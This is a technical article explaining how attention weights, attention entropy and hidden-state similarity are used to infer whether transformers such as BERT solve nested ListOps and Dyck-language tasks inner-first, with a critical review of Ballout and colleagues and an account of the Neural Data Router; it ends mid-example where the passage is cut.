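# Reading Attention Weights to Infer How Transformers Solve Hierarchical Non-Language Tasks

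## What are attention weights, and what is a hierarchical non-language task?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors and revises those vectors layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use it. Its central operation, attention, computes a set of numbers for each position in the input. These numbers, called attention weights, add up to 1 and determine how much each position contributes to the next vector at the position being revised. Researchers can inspect the weights directly.

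Because attention weights are easy to inspect, researchers have tried to infer from them how a network arrives at its answers. Some do this on small artificial tasks with a nested structure, such as evaluating `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4] 3]`, where the inner bracket supplies a number to the outer one. Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) did this with the language model BERT in *Opening the Black Box* and concluded that it simplifies inner expressions first, much as a person would. Researchers dispute whether attention weights can support such conclusions, and much of the dispute depends on how the weights arise and what the tasks require.

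### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A transformer receives its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and typically digits, operators or brackets in a nested-list task. The network replaces each token with a vector of learned numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Attention by itself ignores order. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way. Without the position vectors, the network would treat a bracket that opens before a 9 the same as one that opens after it.

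The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads first gather information across positions, each using its own set of attention weights. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vectors instead of replacing them. The vector for a position after a given layer is that position's hidden state. The base version of BERT, a model built at Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018), has hidden states of 768 numbers and 12 layers of 12 heads each, so one input yields 144 separate tables of attention weights.

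The main reason to look at attention weights is that information can travel from one token to another only through attention, since the feed-forward network never mixes positions. But the weights are harder to interpret after the first layer, because the hidden state at the position of a "2" may then also carry information about the operator, the neighbours or the whole list. A large weight on that column in layer 10 is a weight on this mixed vector.

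### How a head computes its weights

A head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to obtain three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query of the reading position *i* with the key of every position *j*:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position *i* gives to position *j*. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the weights for each reading position sum to 1. Together, these two steps are called softmax.

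This example computes the row of attention weights for the reading position "2" in the expression `[MAX 2 9]`, where `[MAX` is a single token. The numbers are invented, and the vectors are unrealistically short. The query is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Position read | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[MAX` | (2, 1, 3, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 |
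| `2` | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| `9` | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| `]` | (0, 1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The exponentials add up to 31.19, and 20.09 divided by 31.19 is 0.64. In the usual jargon, the "2" attends mostly to its operator.

Dividing by the square root of $d_k$ keeps the softmax from becoming too sharp. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more entries produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training signals nearly vanish. In the toy example, leaving out the division would raise the weight on `[MAX` from 0.64 to 0.86. In BERT, a key has 64 entries, so the divisor is 8. Studies of attention often leave the division out of their printed formulas, as Ballout and colleagues do even though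 they call their formula scaled.

The head then multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the results, so the output is a weighted average of the values. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) defines an attention weight as how much a word counts in computing the next representation of the current word. This definition covers where a head draws its information from, but not what the rest of the network does with the average. The same row of weights is therefore compatible with either taking the largest digit in a list or adding the digits up.

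### Reading a heatmap

A head's attention pattern is the whole table of weights it produces on one input, and a heatmap draws this table as a coloured grid. The rows are usually the reading positions, and the columns are the positions read. In a heatmap of the example above, the row labelled "2" would have its largest weight in the column labelled `[MAX`. The figures in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) use this layout, as do those of Ballout and colleagues, who use lighter colours for larger weights.

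Neither choice is universal. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shades large values dark, and its formulas give each reading position a column instead of a row. Where the numbers are available, it helps to check whether the rows or the columns add up to 1.

A few shapes recur in plots of attention weights. A vertical stripe means that many positions attend to the same token. A line just beside the main diagonal means that each position attends to its neighbour. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half of their weight on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next token. A square block along the diagonal means that a group of neighbouring tokens attend to each other. In a nested expression, this group may match a bracketed part of the expression.

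How heads are combined before plotting can change the picture a good deal. A figure can show a single head, an average over heads, or the largest weight that any head assigns, as in one overview in *The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021). An average can show a pattern that no single head has.

The other concerns special tokens. BERT places the marker [CLS] before every input and [SEP] after it, and Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] receives over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. To make weaker patterns visible, Ballout and colleagues hid these markers and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. Suppose a row gives 0.90 to [SEP] and 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 to three digits. After rescaling, the digits show 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so the row appears to focus strongly on the first digit even though all three digits together received only a tenth of its attention.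 *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, argues that conclusions from the other tokens alone do not seem warranted if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs.

### Attention entropy

With 144 patterns per input, researchers want a number that summarises how focused a head is. The usual choice is attention entropy,

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij},$$

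which runs from 0, when one position takes all the weight, to $\ln n$, when a row spreads it evenly over *n* positions. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat.

A row of four equal weights of 0.25 has an entropy of 4 × 0.25 × 1.386, or 1.39 nats. In a row of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the large weight contributes 0.030 and each small one 0.046, for a total of about 0.17 nats. The worked row for `[MAX 2 9]` lies between them at 0.95. Raising *e* to the entropy gives the number of equally weighted positions that would have the same entropy. This is 4 for the even row, about 1.2 for the concentrated one and 2.6 for the worked one. Clark and colleagues measured 3.89 nats for the [CLS] row in BERT's last layer, which corresponds to about 49 positions in inputs of at most 128 tokens.

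Entropy does not depend on which positions receive the weight. A head has the same low entropy whether it puts 0.97 on [SEP] or on the right digit. The maximum entropy also grows with input length, so comparing short and long expressions requires some correction. There is no dependable rule about which layers are more focused. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* describes early layers as more focused, while Clark and colleagues found particularly broad heads in BERT's lower layers.

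### Encoders and decoders

The original transformer had an encoder, in which every position can attend to every other, and a decoder, in which a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes their weights exactly 0, so a decoder's heatmap is empty above the diagonal. BERT uses only the encoder design, and OpenAI's GPT models use only the decoder design. In a decoder, the row for "2" in `[MAX 2 9]` would put no weight on the 9 or the closing bracket, and the same scores would give 0.88 to `[MAX` and 0.12 to the "2" itself.

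A decoder answers by predicting the next token from the previous ones, whereas an encoder used for classification usually has a small added layer that converts the final hidden state of [CLS] into one probability per class. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points to evidence that relying on [CLS] is a bottleneck, because other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that is missing from the [CLS] vector.

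When the operator comes first in a nested expression, as in `[MAX 2 9]`, an encoder can collect the arguments at the operator's position. A decoder has to assemble the result further to the right, for instance at the closing bracket, because the operator's position can't attend to the arguments that come after it. Even if both followed the same procedure, their heatmaps would look different.

### ListOps

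A hierarchical task is one whose input has a tree structure, so that inner parts affect the value or validity of outer parts. In ListOps, a dataset of nested list operations, they affect the value. Nangia and Bowman (2018) built it to test whether certain networks could learn to parse. Each list starts with an operator and ends with a bracket, and its items are digits or further lists. The answer is always a single digit, so the task is a choice among ten classes. The operators are MAX, MIN, MED (the median) and SUM_MOD, which adds the items and keeps the last digit. In the version by Csordás and colleagues, the median rounds down, so `[MED 4 8 5 [MAX 8 4 9]]` equals 6.

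Ballout and colleagues illustrate the task with a longer expression, writing SUM for the modular sum. Spread over four lines, with a note beside each, it reads:

```
[SUM                         the outermost list
  [MIN 0 1 [MED 5 2 1] 4]    first item, with a list inside it
  1 2                        two plain digits
  [MAX 1 5 4]]               last item
```

Solving what is innermost at each step reduces it to:

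```
[SUM [MIN 0 1 2 4] 1 2 5]
[SUM 0 1 2 5]
8
```

The median of 5, 2 and 1 is 2, and the maximum of 1, 5 and 4 is 5. Once the median is replaced with 2, the minimum of 0, 1, 2 and 4 is 0. The sum of 0, 1, 2 and 5 is 8.

As a tree, the expression has SUM at the root with four branches: a MIN, the digit 1, the digit 2 and a MAX. The MIN branches, in order, to 0, 1, a MED and 4, and the MED has the leaves 5, 2 and 1. The MAX has the leaves 1, 5 and 4.

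This procedure, inner-first reduction, is to solve the innermost expressions, replace each with its value, and repeat until one value is left. It fixes only part of the order. MED must be solved before MIN, and MIN before SUM, but MAX can be solved at any point before SUM. Ballout and colleagues leave MAX until the second step and solve it together with MIN.

Not every step is necessary. The MIN list already contains a 0, the smallest digit, so the answer is 8 whatever the median is. Csordás and colleagues noticed that MIN, MAX and MED can often be answered without all of their arguments, so they generated their own examples in which an expression of a given depth requires computation down to that depth.

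Nangia and Bowman's results suggest that ListOps is hard more because of its nesting than its arithmetic. A network that received the correct tree with each example reached 98.7% accuracy, while the best LSTM, a network that reads tokens one at a time into a fixed-size memory, reached 74.4%. Nangia and Bowman report an average tree depth of 9.6, but their trees also branch between neighbouring items of the same list, so the figure overstates how deeply the operators are nested.

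*Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) lengthened the expressions to as many as 2,000 tokens for a benchmark of long inputs, and fed [CLS] into a ten-way classifier. None of its transformer variants scored above about 37%. In *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025), a modified architecture called Converter reached 60.38%. Scores like these limit what we can learn from the attention patterns, because a model that often fails may have no complete procedure to find.

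### Dyck languages and context-free grammars

Other researchers use Dyck languages, which have nesting but no arithmetic. A Dyck language is the set of correctly balanced strings of one or more types of bracket, so with two types it includes `[()]` but not `([)]`. The standard method for checking a string uses a stack, a pile on which only the top item is accessible. An opening bracket goes on top, and a closing bracket must match the top item, which is then removed. The current depth is the number of brackets on the stack.

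The network's task is to predict which symbols can come next. After `[()]([`, the next symbol can be either kind of opening bracket or `]`, but not `)`, because the last unmatched bracket is square. Ebrahimi and colleagues count an input as correct only if the network predicts the full set of permitted symbols at every position. On this task, the stack method implies that each closing bracket attends to the last opening bracket still unmatched after its own pair is removed.

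Dyck languages are central to formal language theory because any context-free language can be expressed in terms of them (*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, 2024). Many studies cap the nesting depth, on the grounds that people do not nest clauses very deeply. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that attention-based networks can recognise and generate the capped versions.

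All of these tasks use a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace one hidden symbol with a short sequence of symbols. The rules are applied until only visible symbols remain. These replacements form a tree, with the visible symbols as its leaves and the hidden ones as its inner nodes. Ebrahimi and colleagues generate strings with two bracket types from four rules: S becomes `[S]`, `{S}`, two copies of S, or nothing.

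Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied a harder task in *Physics of Language Models*. Brackets mark where a group begins and ends, so a program can pair them off as it reads. The grammars in this paper have no brackets and only a few visible symbols, usually just the digits 1, 2 and 3, and they produce strings of up to 729 digits. In one grammar, hidden symbol 9 can become 1 1 and hidden symbol 8 can become 3 1 1. A pair of 1s may therefore be a complete group or the end of a larger one, and only the wider context shows which.

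The textbook solution is dynamic programming, which here means filling in a table of which hidden symbols could have produced each stretch of the string, starting with short stretches and using them to work out longer ones. This also works from the inside outwards, but it keeps every candidate grouping open until the context rules it out. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) describes how a transformer's neurons could represent the entries of such a table.

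### Why researchers choose such tasks

The basic reason to study such tasks, according to Allen-Zhu and Li, is that arguing that a network's internals match an algorithm requires a well-defined algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what language models do. Ballout and colleagues chose their tasks for a similar reason, since people know how to solve a nested list but cannot explain in comparable detail how they understand a sentence.

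In language, even the correct structure can be uncertain. Nangia and Bowman point out that a sentence often has several valid parses, and that networks can do well on some language benchmarks without any sensible grammar. Clark and colleagues found a BERT head that, in possessive phrases, picked out the *'s* where the standard annotation picks out the possessor, and they decided to count it as correct. ListOps doesn't require such a decision, because a short script can list the value of every inner expression, and a researcher can check whether the heavily weighted tokens match those values.

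Artificial data also lets researchers set the difficulty. They can keep the vocabulary fixed and vary only the depth, as Csordás and colleagues did when they trained on expressions up to five levels deep and tested on ones seven and eight levels deep.

The tasks supply a correct procedure, but it may not be the only one. Nangia and Bowman wrote that they were unaware of any reasonably effective strategy for ListOps that differed dramatically from their reference parses, but they did not prove that none exists. This doubt has already proved justified for Dyck languages, where Wen and colleagues trained transformers to at least 97% accuracy and found that their attention patterns typically did not resemble a stack.

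## How was a procedure read from BERT's attention and hidden states?

In *Opening the Black Box* (2023), Ballout and colleagues trained BERT on nested lists, looked at where attention went in each layer, and compared the tokens that stood out with the steps a person would write down. They interpreted the middle layers as sorting the tokens into their lists, layer 10 as picking out the answer to each inner list, and the last layer as finding the answer to the whole expression. The result covers only one encoder, which was already five years old and, with about 109 million parameters (learned numbers), is much smaller than current language models.

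### Language models on tasks without language

The idea of using a model of English text to evaluate expressions like `[MAX 2 9]` came from earlier work on transfer. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) took GPT-2, a decoder that OpenAI had trained on text, and froze its attention and feed-forward layers. They retrained only the input and output layers, the position vectors and some scaling factors, which make up about 0.1% of the parameters. On long ListOps expressions, this mostly frozen model reached 38.4%, about the same as a transformer trained on the task from scratch. BERT reached 38.3% with the same method.

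Language contributed less to this score than the headline suggests. Lu and colleagues also tested a frozen transformer with random weights, which had never processed any text, and it reached 34.3%. When they matched the mean and spread of the random weights to GPT-2's in each layer, the score rose to 37.4%. So about three of the four points separating GPT-2 from a random network came from the scale of its weights.

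The Osnabrück group (Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger gap between pretrained and non-pretrained models in *Investigating Pre-trained Language Models on Cross-Domain Datasets*, where they trained all the parameters and kept the vectors that the models had already learned for their input tokens. On ListOps expressions of 200 to 500 tokens, BERT scored 63.5%, the encoder-decoder models T5 and BART scored 65.4% and 62.5%, and GPT-2 scored 43.2%. The best transformer without pretraining scored 39.5%. The group took the gap as a hint that pretraining on language had taught the models to reason about hierarchical data. But accuracy alone doesn't show how a model reaches its answers, so in *Opening the Black Box* they examined BERT's attention and hidden states.

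### Training BERT on nested lists

Ballout and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT-base's parameters on 98,000 expressions of 200 to 400 tokens and tested the model on another 2,000. It reached 61.6% accuracy on the usual ListOps operators. Guessing among the ten possible answers would give about 10%.

They noticed that the model could not solve the modular sum. They don't report accuracy for each operator, but a rough calculation indicates how much one unlearned operator can lower overall accuracy. If SUM headed a quarter of the expressions, and the model guessed on those and solved all the rest, it would score 77.5%. Sums nested inside other lists would lower the score further.

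For the attention analysis they wanted a task on which the model could handle every operator. They therefore replaced SUM and MED, the median, with FIRST and LAST, which return the first and the last item of a list. Accuracy rose to 95.1%. (A third task, naming the winner of a Tic Tac Toe game, gave 100%.)

The swap also limits what we can infer from the attention patterns. The examples that contain FIRST or LAST belong to the easier task, so they don't show how BERT gets three in five of the original expressions right.

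### Answers that are already in the input

The new operators also ensure that the answer to an expression is always a digit in the input, an effect that Ballout and colleagues do not discuss. MAX, MIN, FIRST and LAST each return one of the items they receive, and this holds at every level of nesting. A heatmap has a column for that digit, so the answer can show up as a bright column.

The median and the modular sum can return a number that is not in the list. Nangia and Bowman define these operators with the list 8, 12, 6, 3, whose median is 7 and whose modular sum is 9. Ballout and colleagues use a nested sum to illustrate how a person would proceed, and its answer is 8 although it contains no 8. Even if a model reduced this sum from the inside out without a mistake, no column of the heatmap would correspond to the answer, which would exist only as part of some hidden state. Ballout and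 colleagues report that one could often predict the model's output by looking at the attention patterns, and they contrast this with the less clear results from language. Their choice of operators probably explains a good part of the difference.

Attention is also well suited to selecting one digit from a list. Suppose that a head gives each digit in `[MAX 3 9 1 1 7]` a score equal to its value. The softmax turns the scores 3, 9, 1, 1 and 7 into weights of 0.002, 0.88, 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.12, so the head's output is close to the value vector of the 9. With the signs reversed, a head given `[MIN 9 5 0 8 2]` puts a weight of 0.88 on the 0. A modular sum takes more steps. Equal weights can produce the average of the digits, but the model would still need to multiply the average by the number of items and find the remainder after division by 10. This is only a sketch of how a head could select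 a digit, and Ballout and colleagues did not check whether any head in their model works this way.

### Neighbours first, then operators

For their first round of readings, Ballout and colleagues used *exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019), an interactive viewer that draws attention as curves from token to token, for any layer and any selection of heads. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann warned that attention patterns can mislead an analyst who doesn't know what the attended vectors contain, so they added a search for similar vectors to the tool. Ballout and colleagues used the attention view, with the special tokens hidden, and did their own similarity analysis separately.

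One of the expressions is a MAX list of six items: 2, 3, the inner list `[MIN 1 5 6 1 2]`, 1, the inner list `[FIRST 1 4 2]`, and 8.

Both inner lists give 1, and the largest of 2, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 8 is 8.

In layers 1 to 4, tokens attend to the tokens beside them and ignore the brackets. Ballout and colleagues suggest that these layers establish where each token stands in the sequence. They may be right, but BERT probably had this pattern before it was trained on the task. Clark and colleagues found nine heads in BERT, before any fine-tuning, that put most of their attention on the next or the previous token, and six of those heads are in layers 1 to 4. Ballout and colleagues don't report a comparison with the original BERT on the same expression, which would have separated what training on lists added from what was already there.

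In layers 5 and 6, by contrast, most digits attend to the operator of their own list. The 1, 5, 6, 1 and 2 attend to MIN, and the 1, 4 and 2 attend to FIRST. The first 2 attends to MAX, but the 3 next to it in the same list does not. Some brackets also attend to their operators.

Attention carries information from the token that receives the weight to the token that gives it, so in these layers information about the operator moves to the digits, but information about the digits doesn't yet move to the operator. Afterwards, the hidden state at the 5 can contain something like "a 5 in a MIN list". No list has an answer yet, but a digit would need this label before a head could score it in the way sketched above, because a large value should score high under MAX and low under MIN. Ballout and colleagues describe the opposite direction in their opening summary of the results, with operators attending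 to their numbers. Their detailed account of layers 5 and 6 has the digits attending to the operators, and the heatmap for layer 6 agrees with it.

The evidence is weakest for the outer list, whose items are spread across the whole expression. Ballout and colleagues name only one digit as attending to MAX, the 2 right beside it, and simple attention to neighbours would produce the same pattern.

### Layer 10 and the inner answers

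Ballout and colleagues see attention moving towards the final answer, the 8, from layer 7 onwards. Their figure for layers 10, 11 and 12 shows curves from most tokens converging on it. However, the figure includes only attention to the 8, and they acknowledge that other tokens receive attention too. Readers therefore can't use the figure to check their claim that the 8 receives more attention than the other tokens.

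They found something more specific in layer 10. Their example, with its reduction, is:

```
[FIRST 2 3 [MAX 1 5 6 1 2] 0 [MIN 1 0 2]]
[FIRST 2 3 6 0 0]
2
```

The most attended tokens in layer 10 match the second line, and the 2 receives the most attention. Ballout and colleagues compare this to the point where a person has replaced every inner list with its value and has one operator left to apply.

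The answer in this example depends only on the first 2. FIRST does not need the inner lists here, or their results, the 6 and the second 0. Inner-first reduction would produce these results anyway, whereas a procedure that started from the outer operator could skip both lists. Attention to these unneeded digits therefore supports the inner-first reading better than attention to the 2, which any accurate procedure might produce. Ballout and colleagues do not make this argument, and it is limited because some shortcuts would single out the same digits.

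In a second example, the answer is an 8 inside an inner list, and the most attended tokens match the reduced expression except for one missing 0. Ballout and colleagues say this pattern is common in layer 10 but not universal, and they don't count how often it holds.

### One expression as a heatmap

The heatmaps display all the tokens at once. The expression that Ballout and colleagues follow through three layers is given here with the value of each inner list beside it:

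```
[LAST 2 3 4 5
  [MAX 3 9 1 1 7]      9
  [MIN 9 5 0 8 2]      0
  [MAX 1 5 8 3 5]      8
  [MIN 1 0 2 3 5]]     0
```

It reduces to `[LAST 2 3 4 5 9 0 8 0]`, and the last item is 0.

The heatmap for layer 6 has five square blocks along the diagonal, one for each operator. Within a block, the tokens attend to each other, and a bright vertical line at the left edge marks the operator's column. In layer 10, the brightest column in most blocks belongs to the value of that list: the 9 in the first MAX list, the 0 in the first MIN list and the 8 in the second MAX list. The brightest column overall belongs to the 0 that is the answer to the whole expression. In layer 12, this 0 still stands out, but so do tokens that don't affect the answer, such as the 2 and the 3 in the last list, which Ballout and colleagues describe as noise. The contrast between layers 10 and 12 led them to try fine-tuning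 layer 10 alone.

The match in layer 10 is unlikely to be luck, provided that Ballout and colleagues chose the expression before they saw its heatmap. They do not explain how they chose it. Each inner list has five digits, only one of which equals the list's value. A pattern unrelated to the values would have its brightest column on the right digit in one list out of five, and in all four lists in one expression out of 625. A short script could have compared the brightest digit with the correct value for every inner list in the 2,000 test expressions, and the resulting percentage would have been stronger evidence than several more heatmaps.

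The five blocks also show less structure than the expression has. The outer list runs from LAST to the final bracket and contains the other four lists, but its block covers only the opening, `[LAST 2 3 4 5`. Five adjacent blocks show a division into segments. Evidence of a tree would be inner blocks nested inside a larger one, or some other sign of which lists contain which.

Another problem is that this expression and the MAX and FIRST examples above have only two levels, so each needs just one round of replacement before the last operator. They can't show whether the model performs the core of inner-first reduction, which is repeating that step to solve a third level before the second and the second before the first.

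The expression is also short, at about 40 tokens. Ballout and colleagues chose short examples to keep the pictures legible, but the main model was trained only on inputs of at least 200 tokens. If the heatmaps come from that model, as the description implies, they show it processing an input much shorter than any it was trained on.

### What an untrained model would show

A pattern is evidence of a learned procedure only if it is missing, or at least much weaker, in a model that has not learned the task. Lu and colleagues ran into this problem with a simpler task, in which a model receives two five-bit strings and outputs whether the bits at each position differ. They plotted the first layer's attention in their mostly frozen GPT-2 and found two diagonals, because each output position attended to the two bits it had to compare. A transformer whose attention layers had frozen random weights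 also solved the task, and its heatmap showed the same diagonals, only fainter, so pretraining on language had sharpened the pattern but not created it. They could also interpret GPT-2's attention on a second bit task, in which the model had to recall one of five stored strings and attended to the matching one. They found no easily interpretable patterns on the remaining tasks, which included ListOps.

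A baseline can also strengthen a result. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to find each word's grammatical parent from BERT's attention weights and a set of ready-made word vectors. The classifier was right for 77% of the words. When they randomised all of BERT's weights except its word and position vectors, its accuracy fell to 30%, so most of its success depended on what BERT had learned.

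Newer methods still need such checks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model writes a description of each feature, and the feature scores well if the description predicts where it is active. In many settings, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, features from transformers with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones. The random models' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues recommend using random baselines routinely.

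For nested lists, Ballout and colleagues do not report two comparisons that would have been easy to run. One is to run the same expressions through BERT before fine-tuning. The other is to fine-tune a second copy on expressions with shuffled answers, so that it processes the same strings but has nothing to learn about their values. If attention in layer 10 of that copy also concentrated on the 9 in `[MAX 3 9 1 1 7]`, the pattern would not be evidence that the model was solving the task. They also did not intervene in the model, for instance by blocking attention to the decisive 0 in layer 10 and checking whether the answer changed.

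### Entropy by layer

Ballout and colleagues supported the heatmaps with the attention entropy of every head, averaged within each layer. For two short expressions, most of the lowest values were in layers 6 to 11, and layer 6 had the lowest average. For one long expression from the validation data, the lowest values were in layers 6, 10 and 11. Attention was broad again in the last layer, which they explain as a final gathering of information from all the tokens.

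These figures are consistent with layer 6 finding the lists and layer 10 finding their answers. But they add little evidence for this, because they come from the same attention weights as the heatmaps and would be just as low if the attention were equally narrow but on the wrong digits.

Ballout and colleagues hid the special tokens in their pictures but do not state whether they also left them out of the entropy calculation, a choice that can reverse the result. For example, if a row gives 0.9 of its attention to [SEP] and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 33 other tokens, its entropy is 0.67 nats, which looks very focused. Without [SEP], and with the other weights rescaled, the entropy is 3.50 nats, the maximum for 33 tokens. In BERT before fine-tuning, [SEP] receives over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, nearly the same layers in which Ballout and colleagues found low entropy.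 If they included the special tokens, the low entropy may have been present before the model was trained on any lists.

### Similarity between hidden states

The last analysis leaves attention aside and compares the hidden states themselves. For one layer, let *H* be a matrix with a row for each token, so that each row is that token's hidden state. Ballout and colleagues compute

$$S = HH^\top,$$

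where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product of the hidden states of tokens *i* and *j*. They plot *S* as a heatmap, this time with dark blue for high values.

In layer 1, the digits are similar to one another wherever they stand in the expression. Ballout and colleagues trace this to the vectors that BERT learned in pretraining, which is plausible, since digits occur in similar places in English text. In layer 12, they see a different grouping. One of their examples is:

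```
[MAX 3 [MIN 0 5 3 4 5] [MIN 1 8 6 4 5] 5 9]
[MAX 3 0 1 5 9]
9
```

The tokens most similar to each other are those of the second line, together with the two inner operators. In another example, the group corresponds to `[MAX 3 5 4 1 5 9]`. The paper describes the pattern as common across many examples, again without giving a count. It also makes its strongest claim here, that the model solves the task hierarchically and much as a human would.

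The inner operators don't quite belong in that group, because no MIN remains once a person has replaced `[MIN 0 5 3 4 5]` with 0. One possible explanation is that the hidden state at MIN holds the value of its list, in which case it should resemble the 0. The similarity matrix isn't enough to tell whether this is right, but a probe could test it by trying to read the list's value from that hidden state.

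The choice of measure causes a more basic difficulty. A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as on the angle between them:

$$h_i \cdot h_j = \lVert h_i \rVert \, \lVert h_j \rVert \cos\theta_{ij}.$$

Suppose that two tokens have the same vector, (1, 1), and a third has (6, 0), which points in a different direction. The dot product of the identical vectors is 2, while the dot product of either one with the third is 6. By this measure, each of the first two tokens is three times as similar to the third as they are to each other. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths, which gives 1 for the identical pair and 0.71 for the other pairs.

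A few long vectors could therefore produce dark cells wherever their rows and columns cross, which would look like a group of similar tokens in the heatmap. BERT rescales every hidden state at the end of each layer, which limits the differences in length without removing them. It would still be interesting if the decisive tokens had longer vectors than the rest, but that would be a different finding from the one Ballout and colleagues report. They could have told the two apart by dividing out the lengths.

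In BERT's later layers, a single dimension can largely determine which tokens look alike by cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, then removed the most influential of the 768 dimensions and measured it again. The new similarities accounted for only 21% of the variation in the old ones in layer 12, and less than 5% in layer 11. Across the models they tested, such dimensions tended to follow a token's position and punctuation, and they did not influence the model's predictions to the same degree. Subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before comparing vectors corrects the problem.

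Removing the top dimension made almost no difference for the vectors that enter BERT's first layer. The similarity among digits in layer 1 is therefore better supported than the grouping in layer 12, but the argument for a hierarchical procedure depends on layer 12. Timkey and van Schijndel studied BERT on ordinary text, and fine-tuning on lists may have changed which dimensions dominate.

Layer 12 is also an awkward place to look for the procedure. If the classifier uses only the [CLS] vector, as is usual with BERT, the model does not use the digits' layer-12 vectors or the attention from the digits in that layer. The grouping of those vectors may still reflect what earlier layers computed, but it cannot contribute to the answer.

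## Do other transformers work through nested expressions from the inside out?

Some do, but the clear cases are transformers designed to work that way. Researchers studying BERT looked for a procedure inside a finished model. Csordás and colleagues instead asked what a transformer would need to solve nested expressions one operation at a time, changed the architecture to provide it, and then inspected the attention patterns of the trained model, which they named the Neural Data Router.

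### Letting a position wait

In `[MIN 1 7 4 [MAX 2 4 0 8 9]]`, a model that works from the inside out should leave the hidden state at MIN unchanged for a few layers, then update it once the 9 from the MAX list is available. Ordinary transformers have no simple way to do this, because every layer transforms every hidden state.

The first change is to use the same weights in every layer. In an ordinary transformer, a layer that has learned to solve a MAX list can do so only at its own position in the stack. With shared weights, the network can apply any operation it has learned at any step, once the inputs are ready. It can also run for more steps than it did in training. For ListOps, Csordás and colleagues trained with 20 layers and tested with 24.

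The second change, the copy gate, lets a position skip a layer. Let $h_i^{(t)}$ be the hidden state of position *i* after step *t*, and $H^{(t)}$ all the hidden states at that step. The layer first gathers information by attention and then computes a candidate update $u_i$ and a gate $g_i$:

$$a_i = \text{LayerNorm}\left(\text{Attention}(h_i^{(t)}, H^{(t)}) + h_i^{(t)}\right)$$

$$u_i = \text{LayerNorm}\left(\text{FFN}_{\text{data}}(a_i)\right), \qquad g_i = \sigma\left(\text{FFN}_{\text{gate}}(a_i)\right)$$

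$$h_i^{(t+1)} = g_i \odot u_i + (1 - g_i) \odot h_i^{(t)}$$

LayerNorm rescales a vector, the two FFNs are small feed-forward networks, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. When the gate is 0, the old hidden state passes to the next step unchanged, and when it is 1, the update replaces it. Csordás and colleagues start the gate's bias at −3, which gives a gate value of about 0.05, so an untrained model mostly copies and has to learn when to update. The gate depends on $a_i$, which includes what attention has just gathered from other positions, so it can open when an argument arrives.

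Geometric attention, the third change, makes a head prefer the closest match. It replaces the softmax with

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(k_j \cdot q_i), \qquad A_{ij} = P_{ij} \prod_{l \in S_{ij}} (1 - P_{il}),$$

where $P_{ij}$ acts as the probability that position *j* matches what position *i* is looking for, and $S_{ij}$ is the set of positions closer to *i* than *j* is. Suppose that three candidates, from nearest to farthest, match with probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Their weights are 0.10, 0.81 and 0.08. The third candidate matches as well as the second but receives a tenth of its weight, whereas a softmax would treat the two equally. The full version adds a learned term for direction, so that a head can restrict itself to the left or the right.

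Each row of these weights sums to at most 1, and all the weights in it can stay near 0 if nothing matches. This matters for waiting because the weights in an ordinary softmax head must sum to 1 even when nothing relevant is available yet.

### One expression, step by step

Csordás and colleagues traced the trained model on one expression, written here over several lines with SM for the modular sum and the value of each inner list beside its closing bracket:

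```
[SM
  [MED
    [MIN 1 7 4
      [MAX 2 4 0 8 9]       9
    ]                       1
    7
  ]                         4
  5
  [MED 8 5 8]               8
  0 7
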